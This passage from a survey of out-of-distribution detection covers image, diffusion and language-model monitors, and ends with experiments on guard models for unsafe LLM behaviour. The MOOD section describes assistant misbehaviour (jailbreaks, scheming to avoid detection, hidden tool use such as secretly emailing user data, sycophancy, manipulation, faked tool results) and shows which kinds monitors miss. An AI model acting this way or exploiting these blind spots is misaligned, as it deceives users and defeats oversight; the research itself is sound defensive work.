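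Differences in test difficulty explain part of the conflict. Distance scores detect far-OOD texts almost perfectly without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can barely improve them and can make them worse. On near-OOD requests, the original model's activations for different request types overlap, and fine-tuning separates them. In tests with LLaMA-7B and banking requests, fine-tuning raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.896 to 0.958 and that of softmax confidence from 0.720 to 0.936.

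The method of fine-tuning also affects detection. In discriminative fine-tuning, which Uppaal and colleagues used, the developer attaches a classifier with one output per category. In generative fine-tuning, the model learns to write the category's name as text. Liu and colleagues compared the two on film-review sentences and found that every detector did better with generative fine-tuning, which also led to less overfitting. They suggest that generative training groups familiar texts by category while keeping the groups apart from OOD texts. However, they used only one familiar dataset for this comparison. Long training also sometimes worsened the logit-based scores, even with generative fine-tuning.

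With very little data, the choice of score matters more than the fine-tuning. When Liu and colleagues used one example per category, Mahalanobis distance fell to an AUROC of 0.5, because a category's spread cannot be estimated from a single example. Cosine distance still had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99.

The likelihood ratio requires fine-tuning by design. A developer who uses distance-based detection should measure its performance at several points during fine-tuning, on both near-OOD and far-OOD texts, because the model version with the highest accuracy on the in-distribution task may not be the best detector.

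### Diffusion models as detectors

A diffusion model trained on familiar images can check the inputs of another system. The usual method adds noise to an image, lets the model remove it, and measures how far the rebuilt image is from the original. The score averages the error over several noise levels:

S(x) = average of ‖D(x_t, t) − x‖²

Here x_t is the image with noise at level t, and D(x_t, t) is the model's estimate of the clean image. The method assumes that the model reconstructs in-distribution images more accurately than OOD ones.

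In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) prove that OOD images can have a lower average denoising error than familiar ones, even with an ideal model. They divide the gap in average error between OOD and familiar images into two parts. The first is the extra error on OOD images from using a model trained on familiar images, which is never negative. The second is the difference in how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise when each has a model trained on it, which can be negative. Suppose familiar portraits have an average error of 10. Pictures of house numbers might have an error of 4 with a model trained on them, plus 3 more with the portrait model. Their total error of 7 is lower than the portraits' 10, so judged by error, the house numbers look more familiar.

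Li and colleagues observed a failure of this kind in a diffusion transformer, a type of image generator, trained on ImageNet. They used the model's diffusion loss, which measures how badly it removes noise, as the OOD score. This score detected iNaturalist images of wild species reasonably well but failed badly on the Textures dataset. The model often rebuilt noisy texture images accurately, although it had never trained on them.

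Javid and colleagues therefore add a second measurement. They change the noisy image slightly in several random directions and measure how strongly one of the model's internal layers responds. They put both measurements on a common scale, using familiar images, and combine them:

S(x) = γ z_R + (1 − γ) z_J

Here z_R is the rebuilding error, z_J is the layer's response, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. If an OOD image has a slightly low error of −0.5 but a strong response of 3, and γ is 0.5, its score is 1.25, well above the average of 0 for familiar images. Across 12 pairs of datasets, the method raised the average AUROC by about 6 points over the strongest earlier method and ran more than 30 times faster. It uses the layer that best separates familiar images from rotated and flipped copies of them. This selection rule probably suits portraits better than tissue slides, which have no natural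 upright position.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025) detect OOD images without reconstructing them. They add noise in only five steps and record the model's estimate of the noise at each step. The score combines the size of these estimates with how much they change from step to step, and the detector flags images whose scores are unusual compared with those of familiar images. They tested the method on six medical datasets, including blood cells, skin lesions and chest X-rays. The near-OOD images showed diseases or categories left out of the reference data, and the far-OOD images came from the other datasets.

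Using a model pretrained on one large medical dataset, this five-step method had an average AUROC of 0.833 on near-OOD images and 0.937 on far-OOD images, and took 55 milliseconds per image. A reconstruction method scored 0.758 and 0.774 and took 940 milliseconds. The advantage over other kinds of detector is less clear. On the four datasets where a comparison is possible, the five-step method averaged 0.809 and 0.978, and an earlier energy-based model trained with synthetic outliers averaged 0.798 and 0.979.

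The result also depends heavily on the diffusion model's training data. When Abdi and colleagues trained the model on ImageNet's everyday photographs, its near-OOD AUROC on the pneumonia X-rays was 0.456, slightly worse than chance. Training it on tissue images instead raised the AUROC to 0.868. A diffusion model trained on general images is therefore a poor basis for a medical detector, at least with this method.

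### Diffusion models as the system being watched

A monitor for an image generator has to assess whether the model can handle a user's prompt, or whether the finished image is plausible. Evidence on this use is limited. The studies of prompts rely on artificial shifts, and much of the medical work builds test material or checks images against the scanner's measurements instead of testing an OOD detector.

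In *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation*, Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues (2024) detect OOD prompts by generating an image from the prompt, asking a VLM to describe it, and comparing the description with the prompt. If little of the prompt reappears in the description, the image generator probably did not know the concepts. The in-distribution prompts were 20,000 detailed descriptions of ImageNet photographs. Averaged over four image generators, the AUROC for separating these from OOD prompts was 0.91 for prompts about microscope images, 0.89 for satellite images and 0.57 for textures. The researchers suspect that the generators had seen texture images in training, which would mean the texture prompts were not really OOD.

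Differences in wording may explain part of the success, because GPT-4 wrote the familiar prompts and a different model wrote the OOD ones. Another of their tests separated detailed prompts from minimal ones, such as "An image of" followed by a category name, with an AUROC above 0.999. Length almost certainly contributed to that result, since a prompt of a few words can hardly contain most of the words in a full description.

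Berry, Brando and colleagues (2025), in *EMoE*, aim to flag OOD prompts before the image is generated. They use a diffusion model assembled from several existing image generators, called experts. They start four experts from the same noise and measure how much their internal representations differ after the first denoising step. When they translated 10,000 English prompts into Finnish and treated the translations as OOD, the AUROC was 0.739. The Finnish prompts also produced much worse images, which averaged 16.4 on a measure of how well an image matches the original English prompt, compared with 31.4 for the English ones.

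Among 40,000 English prompts, disagreement was far less informative. The quarter with the least disagreement averaged 31.58 on the same scale, and the quarter with the most averaged 31.22. The method can detect a change of language but does little to predict which English prompts will produce poor outputs. A service that refused prompts with high disagreement would turn away Finnish speakers more often than English speakers, much like the monitor that flagged harmless Swahili conversations.

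In medicine, diffusion models can also help turn incomplete or low-quality scanner data into clear images, but they may invent or remove structures. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) gives two examples from other neural networks: an extra fold in a brain, and a knee scan missing the signs of a torn meniscus. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) warns that measures of whole-image quality can miss such local errors. *Tackling Hallucination from Conditional Models for Medical Image Reconstruction with DynamicDPS* (2025) checks brain tissue volumes in the reconstructed image as well as its overall quality.

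Testing a detector requires images whose false content is known exactly. *HalluGen* (2025) creates such images from 1,450 brain MRI slices. A diffusion model restores a degraded copy of each slice three times, once normally and twice with one to three invented patches in known places.

*Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026) draws several CT reconstructions from a diffusion model and flags any that are statistically inconsistent with the X-ray measurements. Because this check compares each image with the patient's own data, it can catch errors that look familiar. But incomplete measurements can fit many different images, some of which may contain invented structures. The study cannot show how many invented structures pass the check, because it defines a hallucination as a reconstruction that fails it. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) describes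 keeping diffusion models from producing realistic but OOD images as an open problem, and warns that uncertainty estimates may make invented details appear reliable.

### Artificial test sets and open-ended use

As with images, a detector can succeed on text benchmarks by using differences unrelated to meaning, such as length. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008 when separating newsgroup posts from short film-review sentences. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.992, but the reversed score would mostly flag short texts, and a detector that only counted words might do almost as well.

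An open-ended assistant has no comparable boundary between in-distribution and OOD inputs. It may receive a recipe, a legal question and a piece of code in one conversation, all of them acceptable. Testing whether a detector can separate newsgroup posts from film reviews does not show how it would treat a familiar subject in an unusual format, or a conversation that slowly changes direction. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that results on particular datasets may not show how well a detector identifies OOD inputs in general, because most plausible OOD inputs remain untested.

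Researchers can create a clear boundary between in-distribution and OOD inputs by controlling the training data. Feng and colleagues could not easily find inputs that were certainly OOD for existing guard models, so they trained their own and left several known kinds of failure out of the data. *At the Edge of Understanding* goes further by training a small language model from scratch, although it also treats jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) as OOD inputs. Tests based on topic or source do not check the model's answers, so they cannot show whether the flagged inputs are the ones the model gets wrong.

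## Experiments on whether flags catch wrong outputs

An OOD detector tests whether an input is unfamiliar, but the people who run a system mainly want to know whether its output is wrong. Unfamiliarity and error are related, because models tend to do worse on data unlike their training data. All four combinations still occur:

| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | It reads an ordinary chest X-ray correctly | It overlooks a faint fracture on an ordinary chest X-ray |
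| Unfamiliar input | It correctly reads an X-ray from a new type of scanner | It reports an apple inside the chest as a breast prosthesis |

A perfect OOD detector would flag everything in the bottom row. A monitor for errors would have to flag everything in the right-hand column.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how far these two tasks differ. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it handles correctly:

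D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the right one. The scope changes whenever a developer replaces the model, whereas the line between ID and OOD inputs depends only on the reference data. That line is also partly arbitrary, but each prediction is either right or wrong. In one example, a classifier named 94% of everyday photographs correctly, then 80%, 55% and 38% as the researchers brightened the images in three steps, and no particular step made the photographs OOD.

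### What a perfect OOD detector would catch

Guérin and colleagues used three collections of small images as reference data: two of everyday photographs, with 10 and 100 categories, and one of house numbers. They paired each collection with nine OOD datasets. Three contained new categories, three contained the familiar test images after a change in brightness, blur or pixelation, and three contained adversarial attacks, small alterations designed to make a model fail. Testing two networks on each of the 27 OOD datasets gave 54 cases.

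Because the researchers knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a perfect detector, one that flags every OOD image and accepts every familiar one. They measured the share of the network's errors that it caught. When the OOD images came from new categories, the median share was below 93%. Every prediction on a new category is wrong by definition, so the detector caught all of those errors and missed only the ones on familiar images. Under covariate shift and adversarial attacks, it caught a smaller share and also rejected many correct predictions.

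The accuracy figures for brightened photographs show how this happens. Suppose the classifier mislabels 630 of 10,000 ordinary photographs and 4,480 of 10,000 photographs from the second brightening step. The perfect OOD detector catches 4,480 of the 5,110 errors, or 88%, but also rejects 5,520 correct predictions.

The share of errors caught also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If only 100 of 10,000 photographs showed new categories, the classifier would make 100 errors on them and about 624 on the others. A perfect OOD detector would then catch 14% of all errors. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, even an OOD detector with high benchmark scores can therefore miss most errors.

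Guérin and colleagues also ranked six real detectors by the OOD images they caught and by the errors they caught, and the two rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, which flags activations outside the smallest boxes that enclose the reference data, had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images. ReAct, which cuts off unusually large activations before computing softmax confidence or energy, helped most clearly when the researchers counted errors. The other detectors used the threshold that best balanced recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct) on the test data. A developer without labelled test data could not choose that threshold.

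### Scoring monitors by the errors they catch

"Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need" proposes judging monitors by whether they flag wrong predictions, which it calls out-of-model-scope detection. Existing OOD detectors can be used for this task unchanged, and the test data should still include OOD inputs. The paper also recommends fitting a detector only to training examples that the model classifies correctly. One network in the study misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but these were often outliers that widened the range of inputs the detector treated as familiar. Leaving out misclassified images raised the average recall of the Outside-the-Box detector for errors from 75% to 77%, with little change in precision.

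This proposal works only where someone can label the errors. A hospital has no labelled scans of a disease that nobody has described, and an open-ended question to a chatbot may have no single right answer. Without error labels, a developer can still measure whether an input resembles the reference data.

A later study that Guérin co-wrote, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), provides some evidence for keeping both kinds of monitor. It tested a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The OOD monitor checks four simple properties of each image, including brightness and the amount of edges. The model-scope monitor compares the network's logits with those from its correct detections. The percentages below follow from the published results.

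| Test images | Images with an error | OOD monitor: errors caught | OOD monitor: correct results rejected | Model-scope monitor: errors caught | Model-scope monitor: correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Medium random noise | 60% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 37% |

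On unaltered images, the OOD monitor rejected correct and incorrect results at almost the same rate, so its flags were of little use for identifying errors. On noisy images, it caught every error, but only because it rejected every image, which is useful if the aircraft should stop relying on the camera in such conditions. The model-scope monitor performed badly on the noisy images, rejecting a larger share of correct results than of incorrect ones, probably because the noise also disturbed the logits it uses.

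Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out clearly unfamiliar images before using the model-scope monitor. With a third monitor that checks the aircraft's position and angle, the combined system caught about half the errors on unaltered images, but it also rejected 39% of correct results. They consider this loss of availability too great for a safety-critical system.

### Answering only when the score is low

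In selective prediction, a model answers only when a risk score is at or below a threshold, and otherwise abstains. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) defines coverage as the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk as the error rate among those answers. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on weighing errors against rejected cases. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as passing the case to a person, the system should pass the case on whenever the chance of error is above 10%.

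Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets four wrong. When the questions are sorted from the lowest risk score to the highest, the errors are in positions 5, 8, 9 and 10. Moving the threshold gives these results:

| Questions answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 100% | 4 | 40% |

A random score would leave the risk at about 40% at any coverage. A perfect score would rank all four errors last and keep the risk at zero up to 60% coverage. The area under the risk-coverage curve summarises the table, and a smaller area is better. Any method can lower its risk by answering fewer questions, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at the same coverage.

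A threshold that keeps risk acceptable on one set of inputs may not on another. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) set thresholds on one collection of programming problems and applied them to a second. The risk stayed largely below the target, although the mathematical guarantee assumes the two collections come from the same distribution. Both contain short programming exercises, so the result is evidence only about a moderate shift.

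### A gate trained on the model's failures

Developers who can label a model's failures can train a monitor to predict them. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes such a monitor for YOLOv8, a network that finds objects in images. The researchers labelled an image unsafe if YOLOv8 missed at least one person in it. Their monitor converts YOLOv8's activations into one vector and the output of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, into another. It learns to make the angle between the vectors small for safe images and large for unsafe ones, and it rejects images with a large angle.

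At a false positive rate of 5%, this gate raised the share of people that YOLOv8 detected in accepted images from 64.3% to 84.5%. Three OOD detectors that used YOLOv8's activations reached only 65.1% to 65.5%. Their AUROC for separating safe from unsafe images was at most 0.54, compared with 0.93 for the trained gate.

The comparison favours the trained gate, because it learned from labelled failures while the OOD detectors saw only safe images. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore trained a simpler classifier on the same labels, using only DINO's output, which reached 69.1%. The labels explain part of the advantage over the OOD detectors, but the trained gate's design clearly matters too.

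Recall among accepted images can also rise without the system detecting any more people. Suppose YOLOv8 finds the only person in one photograph and five of the nine people in another. Its recall is 60% over both photographs, but 100% if the gate rejects the second. Rejecting that image makes people safer only if something else, such as a human operator or an emergency stop, deals with it.

The gain was much smaller on unfamiliar images. Across six kinds, including cartoons, tattoos and bad weather, the trained gate raised average recall from 29.1% to 34.2%, so YOLOv8 still missed about two thirds of the people in accepted images. The best OOD detector averaged 32.8%, and three OOD detectors, including one that used DINO's output, beat the trained gate on sketches. Training on known failures helped most with familiar images, where OOD detection barely helped.

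### Withholding poor summaries and translations

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, applied selective prediction to models that write text. One model was trained to summarise BBC articles. People rated its summaries of BBC articles, other news, Reddit posts and casual conversations from 1 to 5. The researchers then measured how well different scores ranked the summaries by quality, using a correlation with the human ratings that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

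| Score | BBC articles only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Unfamiliarity of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

The unfamiliarity score is a relative Mahalanobis distance, with a large collection of web text as the background. Among BBC articles, it was almost no help in predicting summary quality. It became useful when the inputs came from a mix of sources, because it identified the sources that the model summarised badly. Perplexity was weaker on unfamiliar inputs, and its correlation with quality fell to 0.068 on casual conversations.

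Ren and colleagues combined the two scores by converting each to a percentile rank and adding the ranks. A summary at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for unfamiliarity gets 110, so the system withholds it before one at the 60th and 30th, which gets 90. As they lowered the threshold, the system withheld summaries of Reddit posts and conversations first. It kept all the news summaries until it had withheld about 30% of the total.

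Results for an English-to-French translation model were more mixed. Perplexity was a better guide than unfamiliarity alone unless the system withheld more than 65% of its translations. The combined score did better than either at almost every rate of abstention.

### Using OOD scores to find wrong answers

A language model can also give a wrong answer to an ordinary question. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, adapt OOD scores to detect such answers, counting any incorrect answer as a hallucination. They treat the choice of each token as a classification problem, with every token in the vocabulary as a category. At each step, the model uses its activation vector z to compute the logit w_v·z + b_v for each token v. They can then compute a score designed for image classifiers at every step and average it over the answer.

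One of their scores measures how far z is from the point where the model would prefer a different token. If ĉ is the top token and c an alternative, the distance is

D(z, c) = |(w_ĉ − w_c)·z + (b_ĉ − b_c)| / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖

The method divides this distance by z's distance from the average training activation, then averages over the most likely alternatives, and a small result serves as a warning. Suppose two tokens have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), no biases, and an average activation of (0, 0). For z = (3, 1), the logits are 3 and 1, and the score is 1.41 / 3.16, or 0.45. For z = (3, 2.5), the two tokens are nearly tied, and the score is 0.09.

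Developers rarely have access to an LLM's training data, so Liu and colleagues replace the average activation with the point where the logits differ least. This point is zero for a model without biases. A second score, NCI, measures how closely z's direction matches that of the top token's weights. The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones on commonsense questions (CSQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and AQuA). The "several answers" column shows the best result from three methods that each generate three answers and check whether the answers agree.

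| Model | Test | Perplexity | Several answers | NCI | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | CSQA | 0.632 | 0.642 | 0.661 | 0.692 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 0.696 | 0.743 | 0.763 | 0.764 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AQuA | 0.729 | 0.715 | 0.744 | 0.762 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | CSQA | 0.619 | 0.606 | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GSM8K | 0.715 | 0.762 | 0.758 | 0.772 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | AQuA | 0.717 | 0.726 | 0.782 | 0.782 |

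The distance score needs only one answer and added about 2% to the running time. Comparing several answers works less well on reasoning tasks, perhaps because correct solutions can use different steps. The new scores can have a smaller advantage on trivia questions, where an answer is only a few tokens long.

These gains are useful, but the detectors still miss many errors. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.78 would mean catching about 29% of wrong answers at a false positive rate of 5%. It is also debatable whether this is OOD detection, because both scores mainly measure how strongly the model favors one token over the others, and neither compares the question with reference data. Giving NCI an average activation computed from CSQA's training questions lowered its AUROC on CSQA from 0.661 to 0.628. The results show that scores invented for OOD detection can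 find errors, but not that wrong answers come from unfamiliar inputs.

### Questions that have no right answer

In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) built 2,095 multiple-choice VLM questions that have no correct answer. In one group the correct option is missing, in another all the options are unrelated to the question, and in the third the question doesn't fit the image. They describe the task as an extension of OOD detection, but what must be detected is different, because the image, question and options can each be familiar and still not belong together.

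The main measure is dual accuracy, which counts a success only if the model answers the original question correctly and declines the unsolvable version. This prevents a model from scoring well by refusing everything. When the unsolvable version lacked the correct option, LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.6% and GPT-4V scored 49%. An instruction that allowed the models to reject all the options raised these scores to 37% and 56%.

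*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark to compare ways of making a newer LLaVA model abstain. The paper's own method, steering, identifies internal features that are more active when the model correctly declines to answer, strengthens them while the model reads the question, and weakens features associated with answering. The table shows dual accuracy.

| Method | Correct option missing | Options unrelated | Image unrelated |
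|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 24.6% | 37.2% | 53.4% |
| Instruction to abstain when unsure | 37.7% | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| Best uncertainty score | 41.3% | 49.4% | 54.9% |
| Steering | 30.2% | 45.5% | 57.6% |
| Steering and instruction | 39.5% | 55.5% | 52.5% |

A different method performs best in each column. When the correct option is missing, the image and question still make sense together, and the model's low confidence in the remaining options is the best signal. Steering works best when the image and question conflict, a situation similar to many of the examples Hasanov and colleagues used to find the features. On another benchmark, the instruction to abstain raised correct refusals from 33% to 94% but cut accuracy on answerable questions from 38% to 6%.

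*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models on 1,404 pairs of simulated physics scenes. Each pair has an answerable version and an unanswerable one, in which a wall hides the outcome, the video stops too early, or the question itself is faulty. When the prompt didn't mention abstaining, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer 30% of the unanswerable cases and GPT-5 Pro declined 18%. When the prompt told them to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, the rates rose to 83% and 64%, and both models declined fewer than 5% of the answerable cases.

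The models had more trouble recognising missing visual evidence than a faulty question. Without the extra instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 55% of questions about unpredictable scenes when the question contained a false premise, but on only 6.5% when the video ended before the outcome. Newer models may do better, but these results show that a model's failure to abstain can result more from its instructions than from an inability to recognise the problem.

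The internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, supports this explanation. Simple classifiers trained on its activations separated answerable from unanswerable videos with an AUROC of up to 0.91, even on a type of scene absent from their training data. A monitor could use this signal to block answers the model should have withheld. But the classifiers learned from labelled examples of both kinds, and the researchers used labels from the test scenes to choose the best layer. An OOD detector fitted only to answerable videos might therefore do much worse.

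## Experiments on unsafe requests and misbehaviour in language models

Unsafe behaviour is harder to specify in advance than a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, because it will include kinds that nobody has labelled yet. A guard model learns from labelled examples of safe and unsafe conversations, so the harms it recognises depend on the examples its developers collected.

Llama Guard 3, a widely used guard model from Meta, sorts harmful content into 14 categories. None covers instructions that try to override a model's rules, which are often harmlessly worded. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports that the 1-billion-parameter version had an F1 score (a combination of recall and precision) of zero on test sets made up mostly of such instructions. *AgentHazard* (2026) splits harmful computer tasks into steps that look innocent one at a time. The best guard model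 flagged 27% of the tasks when given all the steps. Three sizes of another guard model, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, flagged between 15.3% and 16.6%, which suggests that training data mattered more than size. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the guard model with the highest accuracy on public benchmarks scored 91.0% on them but 33.8% on new prompts.

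Guard models sometimes generalise to topics missing from their training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a guard model trained without any examples of four risk topics. It did about as well on three of them as a version trained on all topics, but its accuracy fell to 62.2% on the fourth, copyright violations. New kinds of misbehaviour may share much less wording with known harms than new topics do.

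An OOD detector needs no examples of harm, because it measures only whether a conversation resembles the reference data. It can therefore flag a failure that nobody foresaw, but it also flags harmless conversations that differ from the reference data.

### How MOOD tests unseen failures

Feng and colleagues trained their own guard models for the MOOD benchmark and kept the seven kinds of failure used as tests out of the training data, so that the models would not have seen them before. To build the training data, they took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations, and had an LLM answer them with a chosen level of harmful intent. A second model scored how harmful each answer actually was, and they used that score to sort the conversations into safe and unsafe parts.

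| Failure type | What the assistant does | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request that the user has disguised | 583 |
| Missing tools | Pretends that a software tool exists, or that a failed command worked | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool use | Uses a tool without telling the user | 1,488 |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security holes | 1,998 |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its visible reasoning and tries to avoid detection | 1,006 |
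| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 2,203 |
| Controlling | Subtly steers the user into harmful actions | 1,499 |

In one example of hidden tool use, a user asks whether 17 is a prime number. The assistant emails the conversation log and the user's profile to someone else, then gives the correct answer and never mentions the email.

Feng and colleagues used an LLM judge to check that the failures were absent from the training data. Between 93% and 100% of the sampled test conversations had the property that defines their type. The share in the guard model's training data was below 3% for six types and 7.8% for controlling behaviour, and they attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the judge. The test conversations also overlap with the training data in length and reading level, so a detector can't succeed just by counting words.

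### What the detectors added

The table shows recall for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model with 9 billion parameters. Each monitor's threshold is set so that it flags 1% of safe, familiar conversations.

| Test set | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
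| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The averages include the familiar harms in the first row. On the seven unseen types alone, the guard model caught 31.3% and the full combination caught 39.2%. Most of the gain comes from jailbreaks and scheming. Almost all deceptive tool use and insecure code went undetected, whichever detectors were added.

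A developer could get much of the same improvement by accepting more false alarms. The guard model alone had an average recall of 44.1% when its threshold was set to flag 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1%. Adding both detectors raised recall only from 33.7% to 35.5% when the false alarm rate was set at 0.5%.

With guard models built on Qwen2.5, another open family, the 1.5-billion-parameter version with both detectors caught 36.7% on average, about the same as the 32-billion-parameter version without them (36.0%). OOD detection thus made up for a twentyfold difference in size, even allowing for the second small model that computes perplexity. But the large guard model was better on familiar harms (88.6% compared with 84.2%) and on controlling behaviour. Much of the small model's average comes from scheming, where it caught more than the large one even without the detectors (35.8%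 compared with 24.8%).

The result also did not repeat in the Gemma family, where the 2-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors reached 34.8% recall, compared with 40.4% for the 27-billion-parameter model without them. Adding both detectors to the larger model raised its recall only to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings, which were the same for every model size, did not suit the larger model.

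### Why the two detectors catch different failures

Perplexity averages over every token, so it suited extreme sycophancy, where it added 8.7 points, more than twice as much as Mahalanobis distance did. It made detection of deceptive tool use worse, and adding it to the Mahalanobis detector cut recall on hidden tool use from 8.5% to 2.2%. Tool commands follow a rigid format, so their tokens may be easy to predict, and the resulting low perplexity would lower the combined score.

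Mahalanobis distance depends on where a conversation lies among the guard model's activations. Feng and colleagues plotted the two main directions of variation in these activations for the largest Qwen guard model. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line running from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations lay along the same line, so measuring distance from the reference data added fairly little. Conversations with tools or code lay away from the line, and measuring distance brought the largest proportional gains for them, but these gains were tiny in absolute terms. Recall on insecure code, for example, rose from zero to 3.2%. A group can look separate on a plot even when most of its members score below the most unusual 1% of ordinary conversations.

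Part of the problem may be that a guard model learns only the distinctions its training requires, as Li and colleagues argue image classifiers do. Even so, average recall was higher with the guard model's activations (44.8%) than with those of the original Gemma model (39.4%).

Insecure code would be difficult to detect even with better activations. In one example, the assistant writes a working function that deletes a repair record from a database. The wording is ordinary, but the function inserts the record's number into the database command without checking it. A detector that reacted to code would probably flag secure code as well, and MOOD has no secure code to test this on.

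### Training on more kinds of failure

An alternative to OOD detection is to train the guard model on more varied harms. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding some of the seven failure types to the training data. Comparing recall before and after would be misleading because some types resemble each other, and training on one kind of tool deception also helps the model detect the other.

They therefore compared two arrangements. In the first, six guard models each learn one additional failure type, and a conversation counts as caught if any of the six flags it. In the second, a single guard model learns all six types together. Both have seen the same failures, so an advantage for the second would come from learning varied data together. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B on the type left out:

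| Type left out | Original guard model | Any of six guard models | One guard model trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |

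Varied data helped a great deal with scheming in all six models the researchers tested. For most other types of misbehaviour, it made little difference or its effect differed between models. The researchers conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

The test is somewhat unfair to varied data, however, because each of the six separate guard models may flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the single model has to stay at 1%. The single model averaged 51.8% over the seven types, compared with 39.2% for OOD detection with the original training data. Labelled examples seem to help more than a detector when a developer can collect failures related to the ones they fear, but a detector doesn't need such examples.

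### False alarms on harmless conversations

False alarm rates on MOOD's 500 harmless Swahili conversations varied greatly between detectors. The table also includes a third kind of detector, an LLM prompted to state how uncertain it was about whether a conversation was acceptable.

| Monitor | Average recall | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
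| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Perplexity gave most of the benefit of Mahalanobis distance, with about a ninth as many false alarms on Swahili. Swahili is the only kind of harmless novel input in the benchmark, so perplexity may not do as well on other kinds.

A calculation shows how 20 examples can have such a large effect. Suppose that the reference data contain 40,000 English conversations, with a variance of 1 along some direction, and that Swahili conversations lie 100 units away in that direction, which gives them a Mahalanobis distance of 100. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data barely moves the mean, but it raises the variance along that direction to about 6. The distance of a new Swahili conversation then falls to about 41.

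Feng and colleagues see this as the normal way to run such a monitor, with people reviewing what it flags and adding the harmless cases to the reference data. Until someone adds them, the first users of each new kind of harmless conversation still face false alarms. Adding harmless Swahili conversations also makes Swahili as a whole count as familiar, so catching unsafe ones depends more on the guard model, which was not trained on Swahili. MOOD contains no unsafe Swahili conversations, so it cannot show how well the guard model would detect them.

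### Trust The Typical

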